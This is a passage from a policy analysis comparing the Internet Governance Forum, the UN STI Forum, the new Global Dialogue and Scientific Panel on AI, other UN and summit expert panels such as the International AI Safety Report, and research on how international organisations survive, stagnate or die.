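More of the work happens between meetings. As of February 2026, there were 32 dynamic coalitions, which are self-organised groups that may work on one subject for years. There were also at least 178 national, regional and youth forums that follow the IGF's format but run themselves. The advisory group picks topics for policy networks and best practice forums, which write reports on them. In 2025 participants asked for more of these groups than the IGF could afford, according to the IGF Secretariat's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026), and the advisory group limited them to four, including one on AI.

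### Attendance and money

The IGF's 2025 meeting in Lillestrøm, Norway, had 262 sessions, with 3,435 participants on site and more than 6,000 online. CADE's *The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) 2025 Summary Report* (2025) says 165 countries were represented. More than forty ministers, vice-ministers and digital ambassadors took part in the high-level sessions, so the IGF can still attract senior officials.

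Who attends the Internet Governance Forum depends heavily on the host country. The UN's group of Western European and other states, which includes the US, supplied 63% of participants in Norway, and Africa supplied 10%. Government representatives made up 16% of participants in Japan in 2023, 48% in Saudi Arabia in 2024 and 35% in Norway. Over the same three meetings, civil society's share fell from 24% to 11%, then rose to 34%. A forum whose participants change this much from year to year will struggle to build on the previous year's discussions, and the Dialogue will have a similar problem as it alternates between Geneva and New York.

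The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) has very little money. Its secretariat has always depended on voluntary donations to a UN trust fund, and the forum's donor list totals about $20 million for the twenty years to 2025. Finland and the European Commission gave about a quarter of that. The US government gave $350,000 in each of 2013 and 2014 but is not listed for any other year, and China's government is not listed at all. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have given about $650,000 between them in their own names since 2006.

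Income has also been erratic. It fell from $949,000 in 2010 to $191,000 in 2011, and from $666,000 in 2015 to $508,000 in 2016. Both falls came just after the General Assembly renewed the IGF's mandate, so renewal did not bring in more money. The fund's finances have improved since then. The United Nations' *Interim Statement of Income and Expenditure* (2026) shows contributions of $2.42 million in 2025, somewhat more than the donor list does, and spending of $1.90 million, most of it on staff. At the end of the year the fund had $3.25 million available, enough for about twenty months at that rate of spending.

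### Renewals and attempts at reform

The summit gave the IGF a five-year mandate and asked the Secretary-General to examine whether it should continue. The General Assembly renewed it for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015. Neither renewal gave it power to make decisions, and reformers have mostly tried to make its discussions more useful instead.

In 2012 a working group of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, a body of governments, recommended that the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) have more tangible outputs, better funding, wider participation and closer links with other organisations. In 2025 the secretariat was still reporting on how it was carrying them out. In 2019 a UN panel on digital cooperation proposed an "IGF Plus" with a policy incubator, a help desk and a unit to speed up cooperation. The Secretary-General added a Leadership Panel in 2022 to give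 the forum political weight and carry its ideas to decision-making bodies. In 2025 the panel's chair was Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, and its vice-chair was Maria Ressa, who is now a co-chair of the AI Panel.

Members of the Leadership Panel, also dissatisfied, used a session in Norway to ask for permanent status, sustainable funding and a stronger secretariat for the IGF (Digital Watch, *IGF Leadership Panel Event*). Ashton-Hart (2025), a consultant writing on an ICANN mailing list, thought that too many potential participants, evidently governments, still saw too little value in attending. The IGF stands in the way of some of their plans to control the internet, he wrote, but that does not explain all of the absences.

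Governments' decision to create the Dialogue may be the most telling sign of how they judge the IGF. When they wanted a global discussion of AI in 2024, they set up a new forum even though the IGF's mandate covers emerging issues, it had held sessions on AI for years, and it already admitted every government and company. They may have wanted a forum in which governments choose the chairs and the chairs choose the topics.

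### What the 2025 review decided

The General Assembly reviewed the summit's results in December 2025 and made the IGF permanent. The talks nearly broke down. According to Afnic, which manages France's internet domain, delegations challenged dozens of paragraphs in the drafts, and the Assembly's president had to intervene a few days before the deadline. Governments adopted the text on 17 December without a vote. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* describes continuing tension between governments that favour open participation and those that put state sovereignty first.

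Paragraph 99 of the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) makes the IGF a permanent UN forum with a secretariat in the Department of Economic and Social Affairs. It also promises "appropriate staffing and resources, in accordance with United Nations budgetary procedures", but this promise is weak because those procedures leave the amount to later budget negotiations. In paragraph 103, the Assembly invites the Secretary-General to propose, during its 80th session (which ended in September 2026), a way to ensure sustainable funding.

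Some participants had asked for much more. The EU proposed funding the IGF from the regular UN budget, supplemented by voluntary contributions, and giving its secretariat a director. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, a group that works on cross-border legal problems online, proposed reviewing how the IGF is organised and then funding it through a mix of core UN money and voluntary contributions. It argued that any serious discussion of the IGF's funding had to cover its organisation too. The adopted text does not commit to core funding, a director or an organisational review.

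The timing was also poor, because two weeks later the Assembly cut the UN's regular budget. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports that the 2026 budget is $3.45 billion, $270 million less than in 2025, with almost 19% fewer staff posts. The IGF's own description, updated in 2026, still calls its secretariat a project funded by voluntary contributions. By early February, Germany was the only donor listed for 2026, with $1.17 million.

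To make the IGF's work harder to ignore, the Assembly also uses the same text to call on UN bodies to take the forum's outcomes into account, and asks the IGF to set up a dialogue among governments that other participants can join. The text does not require anyone to reply to a particular outcome, and the next overall review of the summit is not until 2035. In *Shaping the Future of the IGF*, Cassa and Esterhuysen (2026) call permanence "only the beginning" and want timelier outputs and stronger links to policymaking, though they would keep the forum free of negotiation. The IGF's first meeting as a permanent body is due in Nairobi on 14–18 December 2026, according to CircleID's *The First Casualty*.

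The record is clear on two of the five tests. The IGF's mandate has survived three reviews, but its funding is still insecure. A forum that cannot make decisions gives opponents little reason to close it and supporters little reason to fund it.

### Has the IGF changed anything?

Caeiro, Zsiboracs and colleagues make the most thorough case for the IGF in *Net Effects* (2024), a study of the forum's effects done for the UK government. They interviewed 48 people and used software to search 1,548 documents for themes. They call an impact direct where they found strong evidence that the forum drove an outcome, and indirect where it contributed along with other factors.

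Their first example of direct impact is the internet exchange point, a facility where local networks pass traffic to each other instead of sending it abroad and back. Africa had barely 12 working exchanges in 2007 and 53 in 2023. The benefits are well documented. According to ICANN and the Internet Society's *Footprints of 20 Years of the Internet Governance Forum* (2025), Kenya's exchange cut the delay on local traffic from 200–600 milliseconds to 2–10, and saved the country's internet providers nearly $1.5 million a year. The IGF's part in this is much less certain. It held a session on exchanges in Rio de Janeiro in 2007, and regional forums discussed them again. But Kenya's exchange opened in the early 2000s, before the IGF first met, and the Internet Society promoted and supported exchanges itself. InternetNZ, which runs New Zealand's internet domain, overstates the IGF's role when it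 attributes the growth to sharing ideas at IGF sessions.

Community networks, which residents build and run where commercial providers do not offer service, are a better example. An IGF dynamic coalition formed around them, agreed a declaration in 2016 that defined them and recommended policies to support them, and helped to publish a manual. Brazil's telecoms regulator endorsed the manual as a model that the country could adopt. This is the strongest single piece of evidence of the IGF's influence, because a regulator endorsed a specific product of an IGF group. Argentina, Bolivia and Mexico introduced licences for community networks, and Kenya planned to support about 100 of them from a public fund. Funding from outside the IGF also mattered, including more than $3.1 million that the Internet Society distributed to 85 community networks between 2020 and 2024.

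The third case is the dispute that led to the forum's creation, over the US government's special role in the domain name system. In 2014 the US government announced that it would give up this role, and its contract with ICANN ended in October 2016. Caeiro and colleagues think that years of discussion at the IGF softened entrenched positions and made the change seem legitimate, which they class as indirect impact. That is plausible, but the US government made the decision, and ICANN's participants worked out the new arrangements. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about US surveillance had also made the old arrangement harder to defend. Nobody can say whether the outcome would have been different without the IGF.

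Other claims have weaker evidence. ICANN and the Internet Society also credit the IGF with helping to spread a set of norms for secure routing, which nine network operators started and more than 1,000 organisations have joined. The IGF's documented contribution is workshops and a mention in a 2019 report. The two organisations concede that the forum's influence is "difficult to trace" because other people carry out the ideas elsewhere.

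These studies also come from the IGF's supporters. The UK government, ICANN and the Internet Society are all among its larger donors. Caeiro and colleagues interviewed 48 people, all with extensive experience of the IGF, who rated their support for renewing it at 4.9 out of 5 on average. People who stopped attending, or never saw a reason to start, might have given a different rating. Counting how often a subject comes up in IGF documents shows what participants discussed, but not whether the discussion changed a policy.

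Critics also struggle to find evidence, because it is hard to document something that did not happen. Still, they can point out that the IGF was carrying out recommendations from 2012 13 years later, that governments set up the Dialogue outside the IGF, and that the Assembly appealed to other UN bodies to take notice of the IGF's work. Governments also did not agree on enhanced cooperation after twenty years of contact at the forum.

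On balance, the "talk without decisions" criticism fairly describes the IGF's annual meeting but not the work that grew up around it. The IGF seems to have helped most where engineers, local groups and regulators could use an idea without waiting for governments to agree. The evidence that it helped is weaker for issues with higher political stakes. That is discouraging for AI, because many of the hardest questions concern what a few governments and companies will agree to do.

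### The science and technology forum

The STI Forum is less well known than the IGF but closer to the Dialogue in form. Its mandate is in paragraph 70 of the 2030 Agenda, which contains the UN's development goals. Poorer countries had long wanted easier access to technology, and the forum was part of a package that also included an online platform and a team of staff from across the UN system.

The STI Forum first met in June 2016. The president of the UN Economic and Social Council convenes it once a year for two days, and two member states chair it. UN staff prepare it using existing resources, with advice from ten people from civil society, business and science. It is meant partly to put people who need a technology in touch with people who have it, and partly to find gaps in what countries can do.

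The STI Forum's formal output is a summary that its two co-chairs write. Unlike the IGF's summary, it has a set recipient, the High-level Political Forum, which is the yearly UN meeting that reviews progress on the Sustainable Development Goals and adopts a declaration negotiated by governments. An idea from the STI Forum could therefore reach that declaration within a few months. But the negotiations are separate from the STI Forum, and diplomats do not have to use anything in the summary. The declaration also does not bind governments.

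The STI Forum appears to have been studied far less than the IGF, so there is little basis for judging what it has achieved. A fair evaluation would check whether proposals in the summaries reached the declarations, and whether contacts made at the forum led to projects that would not have happened otherwise. Until then, its first decade is evidence only that a short UN forum with a modest task can keep meeting. It also has yet to outlast its parent agreement, the 2030 Agenda, which the General Assembly is due to review in 2030.

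### What the Dialogue has in common with the two forums

| Feature | IGF | STI Forum | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of meeting | About a week | Two days | At most two days |
| Who shapes the programme | An advisory group from all sectors; participants propose most sessions | Two government co-chairs, UN staff and ten outside advisers | Two government co-chairs |
| Main output | A chair's summary and messages | A co-chairs' summary | A co-chairs' summary |
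| Where the output goes | UN bodies that choose to use it | The High-level Political Forum | The 2027 review of the Compact |
| Money | Voluntary gifts; the host pays for the meeting | Existing UN resources | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts |
| Work between meetings | Coalitions, policy networks and at least 178 offshoots | A UN staff team and an online platform | Consultations among governments before the 2027 review |
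| Scientific panel of its own | No | No | Yes |

All three forums admit every government, along with companies and civil society, and none can make binding decisions. The table shows that the Dialogue is more like the STI Forum than the IGF in its length, government co-chairs and reliance on existing UN staff, although people usually compare it with the IGF. It is also less open than the IGF. According to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, the Dialogue is only "partly open" to civil society, and organisations admitted to one session should not assume they can attend the next.

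The best evidence of the IGF's influence comes from coalitions and local forums that worked all year, and the founding resolution gives the Dialogue neither. Two days of speeches are unlikely to produce a manual that a regulator endorses. Outsiders could form such groups around the Dialogue without permission, as they did around the IGF, but they would need money and a reason to think the Dialogue will last.

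The Dialogue has two advantages over the older forums. The Panel's report gives participants a common account of the evidence before they start to argue, whereas IGF participants each bring their own. The common understandings of 2027 also give governments a reason to discuss substance with each other within the Dialogue's own process. In Tunis, governments moved such discussions to a separate track, where they stalled.

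## Other scientific panels created by the UN and by AI summits

Five smaller UN panels and two AI bodies that governments set up outside the UN are a better match for the AI Panel than the IPCC is. People usually compare the AI Panel with the IPCC, which is unusually large and which governments control unusually closely. These seven bodies provide less evidence than the IPCC, because most are young and one does not exist yet, but they show how panels fare with few staff, little money and, in most cases, no plenary.

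### Radiation, oceans and sustainable development

The General Assembly created UNSCEAR, the committee on atomic radiation, in December 1955. The year before, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test had sickened Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Assembly decides which states belong to the committee (15 at first, 31 now), and each sends its own scientists. The delegations agree on the reports among themselves and submit them to the Assembly. The first report appeared in 1958. UNSCEAR evaluates the sources and effects of radiation, and leaves safety standards and economic costs to other bodies.

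UNSCEAR credits its first two reports with providing the scientific basis for the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere. This is hard to check, because the Cuban missile crisis and public alarm about fallout also pushed governments towards a treaty. There is better evidence for a more routine use of its work. Velasco and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses UNSCEAR's findings in its safety standards, which have to include dose limits. To set those limits, the IAEA needs to know how much harm a given dose does.

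The UN's regular budget pays for UNSCEAR, which has helped it last for seven decades, though on a small scale. In the 2000s the committee complained that its secretariat depended on a single professional post.

Velasco and colleagues also think that panels with a direct mandate from the Assembly influence negotiations more than other panels do. They give no data for this, and Velasco heads AI policy at the UN office that coordinates the AI Panel's secretariat. The World Ocean Assessment, which also has an Assembly mandate, is a reason to doubt their view.

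Governments agreed at the 2002 Johannesburg summit to start regular assessments of the oceans. They then spent years on an "assessment of assessments", a study of how existing reviews of the oceans worked, before authorising a new one. The first World Ocean Assessment came out in 2015, 13 years after the summit, and the General Assembly approved its summary that December. Regional groups of member states nominate the core experts for these assessments, and a working group open to every member state oversees their work. UN legal staff run the secretariat, and a voluntary trust fund helps pay other costs.

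According to Velasco and colleagues, the assessment informed the priorities of the UN's decade of ocean science, which began in 2021, and supplied evidence for the UN's development targets on oceans. But governments had adopted those targets in September 2015, three months before they approved the assessment's summary, so the assessment probably did more to support the targets than to set them. The science decade did use the assessment, though a research programme is easier to influence than a fisheries ministry. The assessment seems to have been much less influential than UNSCEAR, despite the Assembly's formal approval.

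The rules for the Global Sustainable Development Report are the closest older match for the AI Panel's. Governments discussed such a report at the Rio summit of 2012, and UN staff wrote the first few editions. In 2016 governments gave the job to a group of 15 independent scientists, who report every four years. The Secretary-General appoints a new group for each edition after consulting member states. Staff from six UN organisations support the scientists, and some governments give extra money. The text does not need governments' approval. The first group published its report in September 2019, about three years after governments settled the terms.

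Finland's national commission on sustainable development organised a 2022 strategy around areas of change taken from that report. At the UN, however, the 2019 report came too late to have much effect. It came out the same month that world leaders met to review the development goals, and diplomats had already negotiated most of the leaders' declaration. The AI Panel could have the same problem in 2027 if its annual report arrives after governments have settled what they want to say in the common understandings.

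### Two panels that governments agreed to in 2024

In September 2024, the month they adopted the Compact, governments also called for a panel on antimicrobial resistance, in which bacteria and other microbes stop responding to drugs. A UN coordination group had recommended one in 2019. Their political declaration invited four organisations to establish the panel in 2025, "making use of existing resources", according to South Centre's *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance (IPEA)* (2025). The four are the World Health Organization (WHO), UNEP, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health.

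The four organisations setting up an independent panel on antimicrobial resistance missed their planned launch date of 10 December 2025. In September 2026, *The Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance* (Poirier, 2026) still called the panel "forthcoming". In November, Global Strategy Lab's *Help shape the future of global AMR evidence and policy!* (2026) gave the launch date as "later this year". But the organisations' joint secretariat has drafted the founding documents, including a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for choosing topics. Ministers are due to discuss antimicrobial resistance in Abuja on 6–8 December 2026.

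The same argument over government control that delayed the AI Panel's terms came up during the drafting. An early draft had a plenary of member states and experts. The draft of November 2025 dropped it and gave decisions to a committee of 30 experts, with governments attending only as observers. South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries, had wanted a simpler plenary rather than none. It warned that countries too poor to send observers would have little say in the panel's work. It also objected that the secretariat would pick the first experts, and that the four organisations would both run the secretariat and sit on the committee.

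Governments agreed to create the AI Panel and the panel on antimicrobial resistance in the same month and told both to rely on existing resources, yet the AI Panel had published a preliminary report before the other panel had any members. One likely reason is that member states negotiated the AI Panel's terms themselves but left the design of the other panel to four organisations, each with its own governing body. Funding may matter as much. *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) describes budget cuts and "leadership questions" at the UN bodies responsible. AI also gets far more political attention than drug-resistant infections, which directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019.

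The other new panel, on the effects of nuclear war, has moved much faster. Ireland and New Zealand proposed it, and the Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on 1 November 2024 by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024). France, Russia and the UK voted against. The US abstained and China voted in favour, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December.

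The Secretary-General appointed the nuclear war panel's 21 members in July 2025, choosing from governments' nominations and a public call. Unlike the AI Panel's members, they did not need the Assembly's approval. They first met on 4 September 2025, when Nakamitsu (2025) welcomed them for the UN in *Remarks at the First Meeting of the Independent Scientific Panel*. Since then the panel has briefed governments and held a public consultation in New York. *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (2026), a schedule from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists a session in Geneva for September 2026. The chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, said in April that the panel's report would come out in 2027, according to Pugwash's *NPT side event "Effects of a Nuclear War"* (2026).

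Unlike the AI Panel, this panel has a costed claim on the UN's regular budget. The UN estimated the extra cost at $61,400 for 2025, $109,800 for 2026 and $128,900 for 2027, or about $300,000 in all. This very small budget covers translation, webcasts, video links and the chair's travel. The panel may also commission studies, including computer models of a nuclear war's effects, but the estimate includes no money for them.

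The Assembly has promised to consider the nuclear panel's report at its 82nd session, when it also reviews the Compact. It has made no equivalent promise to the AI Panel. However, the Assembly may consider the nuclear report without acting on it. The UN's last study of the subject dates from 1988, and three nuclear-armed states voted against a new one.

The nuclear case shows that the Assembly can create an expert panel on a military subject over the objections of major powers, if the sponsors accept a vote instead of consensus. With a vote, the AI Panel could have had a stronger mandate, but it would probably have lost some of the countries whose companies it most needs to hear from.

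### From an "IPCC for AI" to a partnership

The idea of an "IPCC for AI" predates the AI Panel by several years. President Emmanuel Macron of France was promoting it by 2018. That December, he and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. They wanted it to bring together scientists, governments, companies and civil society, and to become a reference point for research on the effects of AI. It would also support the responsible adoption of AI, a broader and less scientific task than the IPCC's.

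France and Canada hoped to launch the panel through the G7, but the US resisted. US officials worried about rules that would burden American companies and about duplicating the work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that was writing its own AI principles. The project started in June 2020 under a new name, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The US joined shortly before the launch, presenting the partnership partly as a way for democracies to counter China's approach to AI.

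The new name reflected a change of purpose. GPAI had 15 founding members, counting the EU, and the OECD hosted its secretariat. Its experts worked in groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work and innovation, and France and Canada each paid for a centre to support them. The groups published their first reports within months, but these were studies and practical projects on separate subjects, and GPAI did not produce a regular assessment of what was known about AI. In July 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's own AI work and kept the name.

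GPAI's reports may have helped individual ministries, but governments did not treat GPAI as the scientific panel its founders had first described. When they wanted an assessment of advanced AI in 2023, they commissioned a new one. By then several people had proposed such a panel again, without suggesting GPAI for the role. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Joseph Bak-Coleman and others for an IPCC-like body on digital technology. In September of that year, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen asked for a similar panel on AI. In October, Mustafa Suleyman, Eric Schmidt and others called in the *Financial Times* for an independent expert panel to tell governments what AI could do and what might come next.

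Many people who called for an IPCC for AI had in mind the IPCC's scientific authority rather than its procedures. The *Financial Times* proposal, for example, put experts in charge instead of diplomats. So the AI Panel is closer to what these people asked for than to the IPCC.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley Park in November 2023 supported a report on the science of advanced AI, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. The second edition followed in February 2026, shortly before an AI summit in New Delhi.

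Bengio and a team of writers draft the International AI Safety Report, with contributions from about 100 experts. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated people to an advisory panel. The US and China were among the nominating countries for the first edition. The advisers comment on drafts but cannot veto any of the text, and the independent experts have the final say over the content. The UK government funds the report, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Velasco and colleagues credit the report with pioneering rapid "consensus sprints" and suggest that the AI Panel could combine these short, targeted reviews with comprehensive ones.

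The International AI Safety Report is yearly, but its writers found that too slow for AI, so they published two shorter updates between editions, in October and November 2025. The first was mainly about new capabilities and the second was about safeguards. The Panel's thematic briefs could serve the same purpose.

California is one of the clearer cases of the Safety Report being used. After vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on regulating the most advanced models. The group cited the Safety Report in its own report of June 2025, and legislators drew on the group's advice in a transparency law that Newsom signed in September. The Safety Report's influence did not depend on any government having approved it, but nobody can say how much the law would have differed without it, since the group used many other sources.

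The report has been less successful at holding the attention of the summits it was written for. The Paris summit of February 2025 emphasized investment and adoption much more than Bletchley had, even though the first full report had come out only days earlier. *Time* reported that the US declined to back the second edition. The writers could publish without US support, just as the IPCC has kept American scientists after the US government left. Losing the UK would be a bigger problem, because no treaty or UN resolution obliges anyone else to fund the report in its place.

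### Two reports with the same chair

The Assembly appointed the UN Panel, which Bengio co-chairs, about ten days after the Safety Report's second edition came out. The Panel and the Safety Report have much the same task, since both review published research roughly once a year without recommending policies. They also depend on many of the same sources, including companies' own tests of their models.

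The division of labour is fairly sensible on paper. The Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and its second edition concentrated on emerging risks from the most capable models. The Panel has to cover other kinds of AI too, and opportunities and impacts as well as risks. It also has a much larger constituency, since every UN member state had a part in appointing its members. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment and the University of Oxford suggested a similar split in 2024, with a broad UN assessment alongside a narrower independent one on risks.

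In practice the subjects are harder to separate, because a complete account of AI's impacts has to include the risks of the most capable models. The Panel therefore has to cover ground that the Safety Report has already covered in more depth. If the Panel reuses that work, it will save its small secretariat time it badly needs, but governments outside the AI summits could reasonably ask whether the UN had just reissued a British-funded report. If the Panel starts again from the original studies, two groups with overlapping leadership may describe the same evidence differently, and officials will then quote whichever version supports their position.

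Having one person in both jobs should reduce accidental contradictions but also concentrates influence. Bengio has warned for years that people could lose control of advanced AI. Governments that think such warnings distract from problems like unequal access may suspect the Panel of the same emphasis, whatever its other 39 members write. Sharing the chair with Maria Ressa and disclosing conflicts of interest should help. The nuclear war panel's chair, Cetto, was more cautious and resigned from the advisory committee of a UN science programme on becoming chair, according to TWAS, an academy for scientists from developing countries.

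The Panel should say in each report which findings it takes from the Safety Report and which it has checked itself, so that it can reuse good work openly. Merging the two looks less attractive, because keeping them separate gives some protection if either fails. The Safety Report can be published without UN politics, and the Panel can continue if the British government loses interest.

### Which panels do governments use?

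The times in the table run from the political decision to create each body to its first report.

| Body | Who created it | Who picks the experts | Who approves the reports | Who pays | Time to first report | Use or neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCEAR | General Assembly, 1955 | 31 member states | The committee's delegations | UN regular budget | Under 3 years | The IAEA uses its findings in safety standards |
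| World Ocean Assessment | Johannesburg summit, 2002, then the Assembly | Regional groups of states | The Assembly approved the first summary | UN staff and voluntary gifts | 13 years | Informed the UN's decade of ocean science |
| Global Sustainable Development Report (independent scientists) | Governments, 2016, after the Rio summit | Secretary-General, after consulting states | The authors | UN staff and voluntary gifts | About 3 years | Finland built a strategy on it; too late for the 2019 UN declaration |
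| Panel on antimicrobial resistance | UN meeting, 2024, through four organisations | The secretariat picks the first members, under the 2025 draft | The experts, under the 2025 draft | Existing resources; no assured funding | None after 2 years | Not yet set up |
| Panel on the effects of nuclear war | General Assembly, 2024 | Secretary-General | The experts; the Assembly will consider the report | UN regular budget | About 3 years, if on time | Report due in 2027 |
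| GPAI | France and Canada, 2018, then 15 founding members | Members' nominations and open applications | The expert groups | Members, mainly France and Canada for the two centres | About 2 years | Governments commissioned a separate assessment in 2023 |
| International AI Safety Report | Bletchley summit, 2023 | The chair picks writers; states nominate advisers | The chair and writers | UK government | 6 months (interim), 15 months (full) | California's expert group cited it |

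These seven cases support few general conclusions. Two of the bodies have yet to publish anything, and GPAI never became the panel its founders had planned. Only the other four produced assessments whose use can be judged, and those differ in age, subject and design. The table also includes only recorded examples of use, so it would miss a ministry that relied on the ocean assessment without saying so.

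Given those limits, the feature that best fits the pattern is having a regular user that needs the panel's findings. UNSCEAR has such a user, the IAEA. The ocean and sustainable development reports go to all governments, and their recorded uses are scattered.

Panels on health support the same conclusion. In *Lessons learnt from other scientific panels on, or related to, human health*, Edwards and Goh compared six panels chosen from a list of about 30. One was a private commission that recommends exposure limits for electromagnetic fields, such as those from mobile phones. More than 100 countries have adopted its guidelines, although critics accuse it of having industry links and choosing its evidence selectively. The guidelines gave regulators the numerical limits they needed. The AI Panel cannot fully copy this approach because it is not allowed to make recommendations.

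Another of the six advises a committee of governments on food security. The committee draws on the panel's reports when agreeing policies on subjects such as land tenure and nutrition, though an evaluation found that governments could have used the panel more. The panel that reviewed the response to COVID-19 for WHO was the most independent of the six and had a large staff, but it was temporary. Edwards and Goh think its temporary status put its recommendations at risk of going unused, though the panel did influence debates on reforming WHO.

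Edwards and Goh conclude that a panel's position among other institutions may matter more than its internal structure. This fits the other cases, but Edwards and Goh have limited evidence for it. They found little variation in structure among the panels they studied, so comparing those panels cannot show how much structure matters.

Government approval explains less of a report's influence than admirers of the IPCC might expect. The Assembly approved the ocean assessment's summary, with modest results, while California's experts used a Safety Report that no government had approved. Seeking approval can also give governments a formal occasion to refuse it. An agricultural assessment completed in 2008 involved more than 400 experts, but when it went to a plenary of governments, the US, Canada and Australia refused to endorse it fully. The assessment had criticised industrial agriculture, and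 Velasco and colleagues attributed the rejection to economic interests and entrenched policies.

Funding seems to affect how long a panel lasts more than whether anyone uses its work. UNSCEAR has had regular UN funding and has lasted a long time, while the Safety Report got attention quickly with a single national sponsor. Speed probably matters more for AI than for the other panels' subjects. Experts produced the Safety Report, a large assessment, in about a year, so the Panel's annual schedule is realistic if it has enough staff. The 13 years it took to get an ocean assessment are a poor guide for the Panel, which has already published.

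No institution has to use the AI Panel's findings as the IAEA uses UNSCEAR's. The Panel could partly make up for this by choosing thematic briefs on questions that public bodies already face. Regulators and AI safety institutes in several countries, for example, already have to judge how reliable companies' tests for dangerous capabilities are. A brief on that question would be useful to them even if it recommended no policy.

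## Statistics on the survival and influence of international bodies

Seven panels are too few to show how often new international bodies fail. Political scientists have counted hundreds of international organisations, enough for statistics, though most differ a lot from the AI Panel and the Dialogue. Their counts are much more useful for estimating the chance that the two bodies lapse than the chance that anyone will use what the Panel writes.

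### How often organisations die

The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 international organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, and found that 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Scholars had long assumed that such organisations hardly ever close. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) cites the 39% figure.

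The count of deaths includes organisations that merged with others, gave way to a successor, or showed no activity for more than ten years. Members dissolved 58 organisations, another 48 became inactive, and only four ended because their founding treaties expired. Missed meetings may therefore be a better warning sign for the AI bodies than the date of the 2027 review. But most organisations never had an expiry date, so the four cases don't show that deadlines are harmless.

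The organisations that ended did so at an average age of 23, and 47 of them ended within ten years of their founding. Since every organisation in the data had existed for less than ten years only if it ended early, those 47 are about 8% of the 561 that could have done so. This is the closest figure to a base rate for either AI body lapsing by 2035, but it is probably too low. The count ignores an organisation's silence until the silence has lasted ten years, whereas a body that has to meet or report every year lapses as soon as it misses a meeting or report.

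Some of the patterns favour the AI bodies. Organisations open to the whole world survived much better than regional ones, and European organisations were about seven times as likely to end as global ones. Organisations with technical or scientific tasks also survived well. Older organisations were more likely to survive, which is a disadvantage for bodies founded in 2025. Organisations with many members also survived better, but successful organisations attract members, so a large membership may be as much a result of success as a cause.

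International organisations also tended to end in waves. In the 1990s, after the Cold War, 18% of existing organisations ended, compared with 5% in the 1980s, and the rates around the two world wars were higher still. If the current rivalry between major powers turns into an upheaval on that scale, the long-run average will understate the risk of an organisation ending.

When an international organisation closes, another institution often continues its work. Dijkstra et al. (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, examined 26 major organisations that had closed and found that legal arrangements and assets carried over to other institutions in 21 cases. The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees, for example, succeeded the International Refugee Organization. Governments could likewise hand the AI Panel's task to another body, though that body would inherit little besides the Panel's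 reports and working methods.

### Zombie organisations

An organisation can also keep its office open and achieve very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, calls these organisations zombies and tries to count them in a sample of 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. All 70 had a secretariat and were meant to promote free trade among their members.

Gray classed an organisation as dead in any year in which the *Yearbook of International Organizations* omitted it or listed it as inactive. For organisations that still met, Gray predicted how much the members should trade with each other from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. An organisation counted as alive if its members traded at least as much as predicted, and as a zombie if they traded less. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

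This test is crude because trade depends on many things besides a secretariat, and members can trade heavily while their organisation does nothing. It can also miss success in other fields. For example, the Economic Community of West African States never did much for trade but became an important peacekeeper. Still, Gray's scores agreed closely with ratings that other researchers had made by different methods, so the finding that a large minority of organisations are barely functioning is probably right.

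The idea of a zombie is hard to apply to the Dialogue because its task is to hold a discussion, and a meeting that nobody used would still fulfil that mandate. The same is true of the IGF. The idea is easier to apply to the Panel, because an annual report that no public body relies on is easy to recognise.

Gray attributes much of the difference between living organisations and zombies to their staff. Organisations were more likely to be alive if their secretariats could act independently and were in cities where skilled people wanted to live. Gray measured a city's attractiveness by the extra pay the US State Department gives employees for hardship there. The Caribbean Community, whose secretariat is in Georgetown, Guyana, had trouble filling senior posts after the country fell behind its neighbours and the city became more dangerous.

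The statistical support for this explanation is uneven. The secretariat's independence had no clear effect in a model that predicted only whether an organisation was a zombie, and the city where it was based had no clear effect in a model that predicted only whether an organisation died. Location should not hurt the AI bodies, since they work out of Geneva and New York, but borrowing staff from other parts of the UN is a difficulty for them.

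In a later policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray suggests a simpler way to judge any organisation, by comparing its meetings and activities with their past level. The possible verdicts are life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. This method would suit the Panel and the Dialogue better than a test based on trade, but nobody can apply it until the two bodies have a few years of activity to compare.

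### Which organisations survive

Debre and Dijkstra studied whether an organisation's design affects how long it lasts, using a sample of 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014. They balanced the sample by region and subject and made sure to include prominent organisations such as the UN and NATO. By 2014, 89 still existed, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced and 9 had merged into another organisation. Excluding replacements and mergers, the death rate was 24%, well below the 39% in the larger count.

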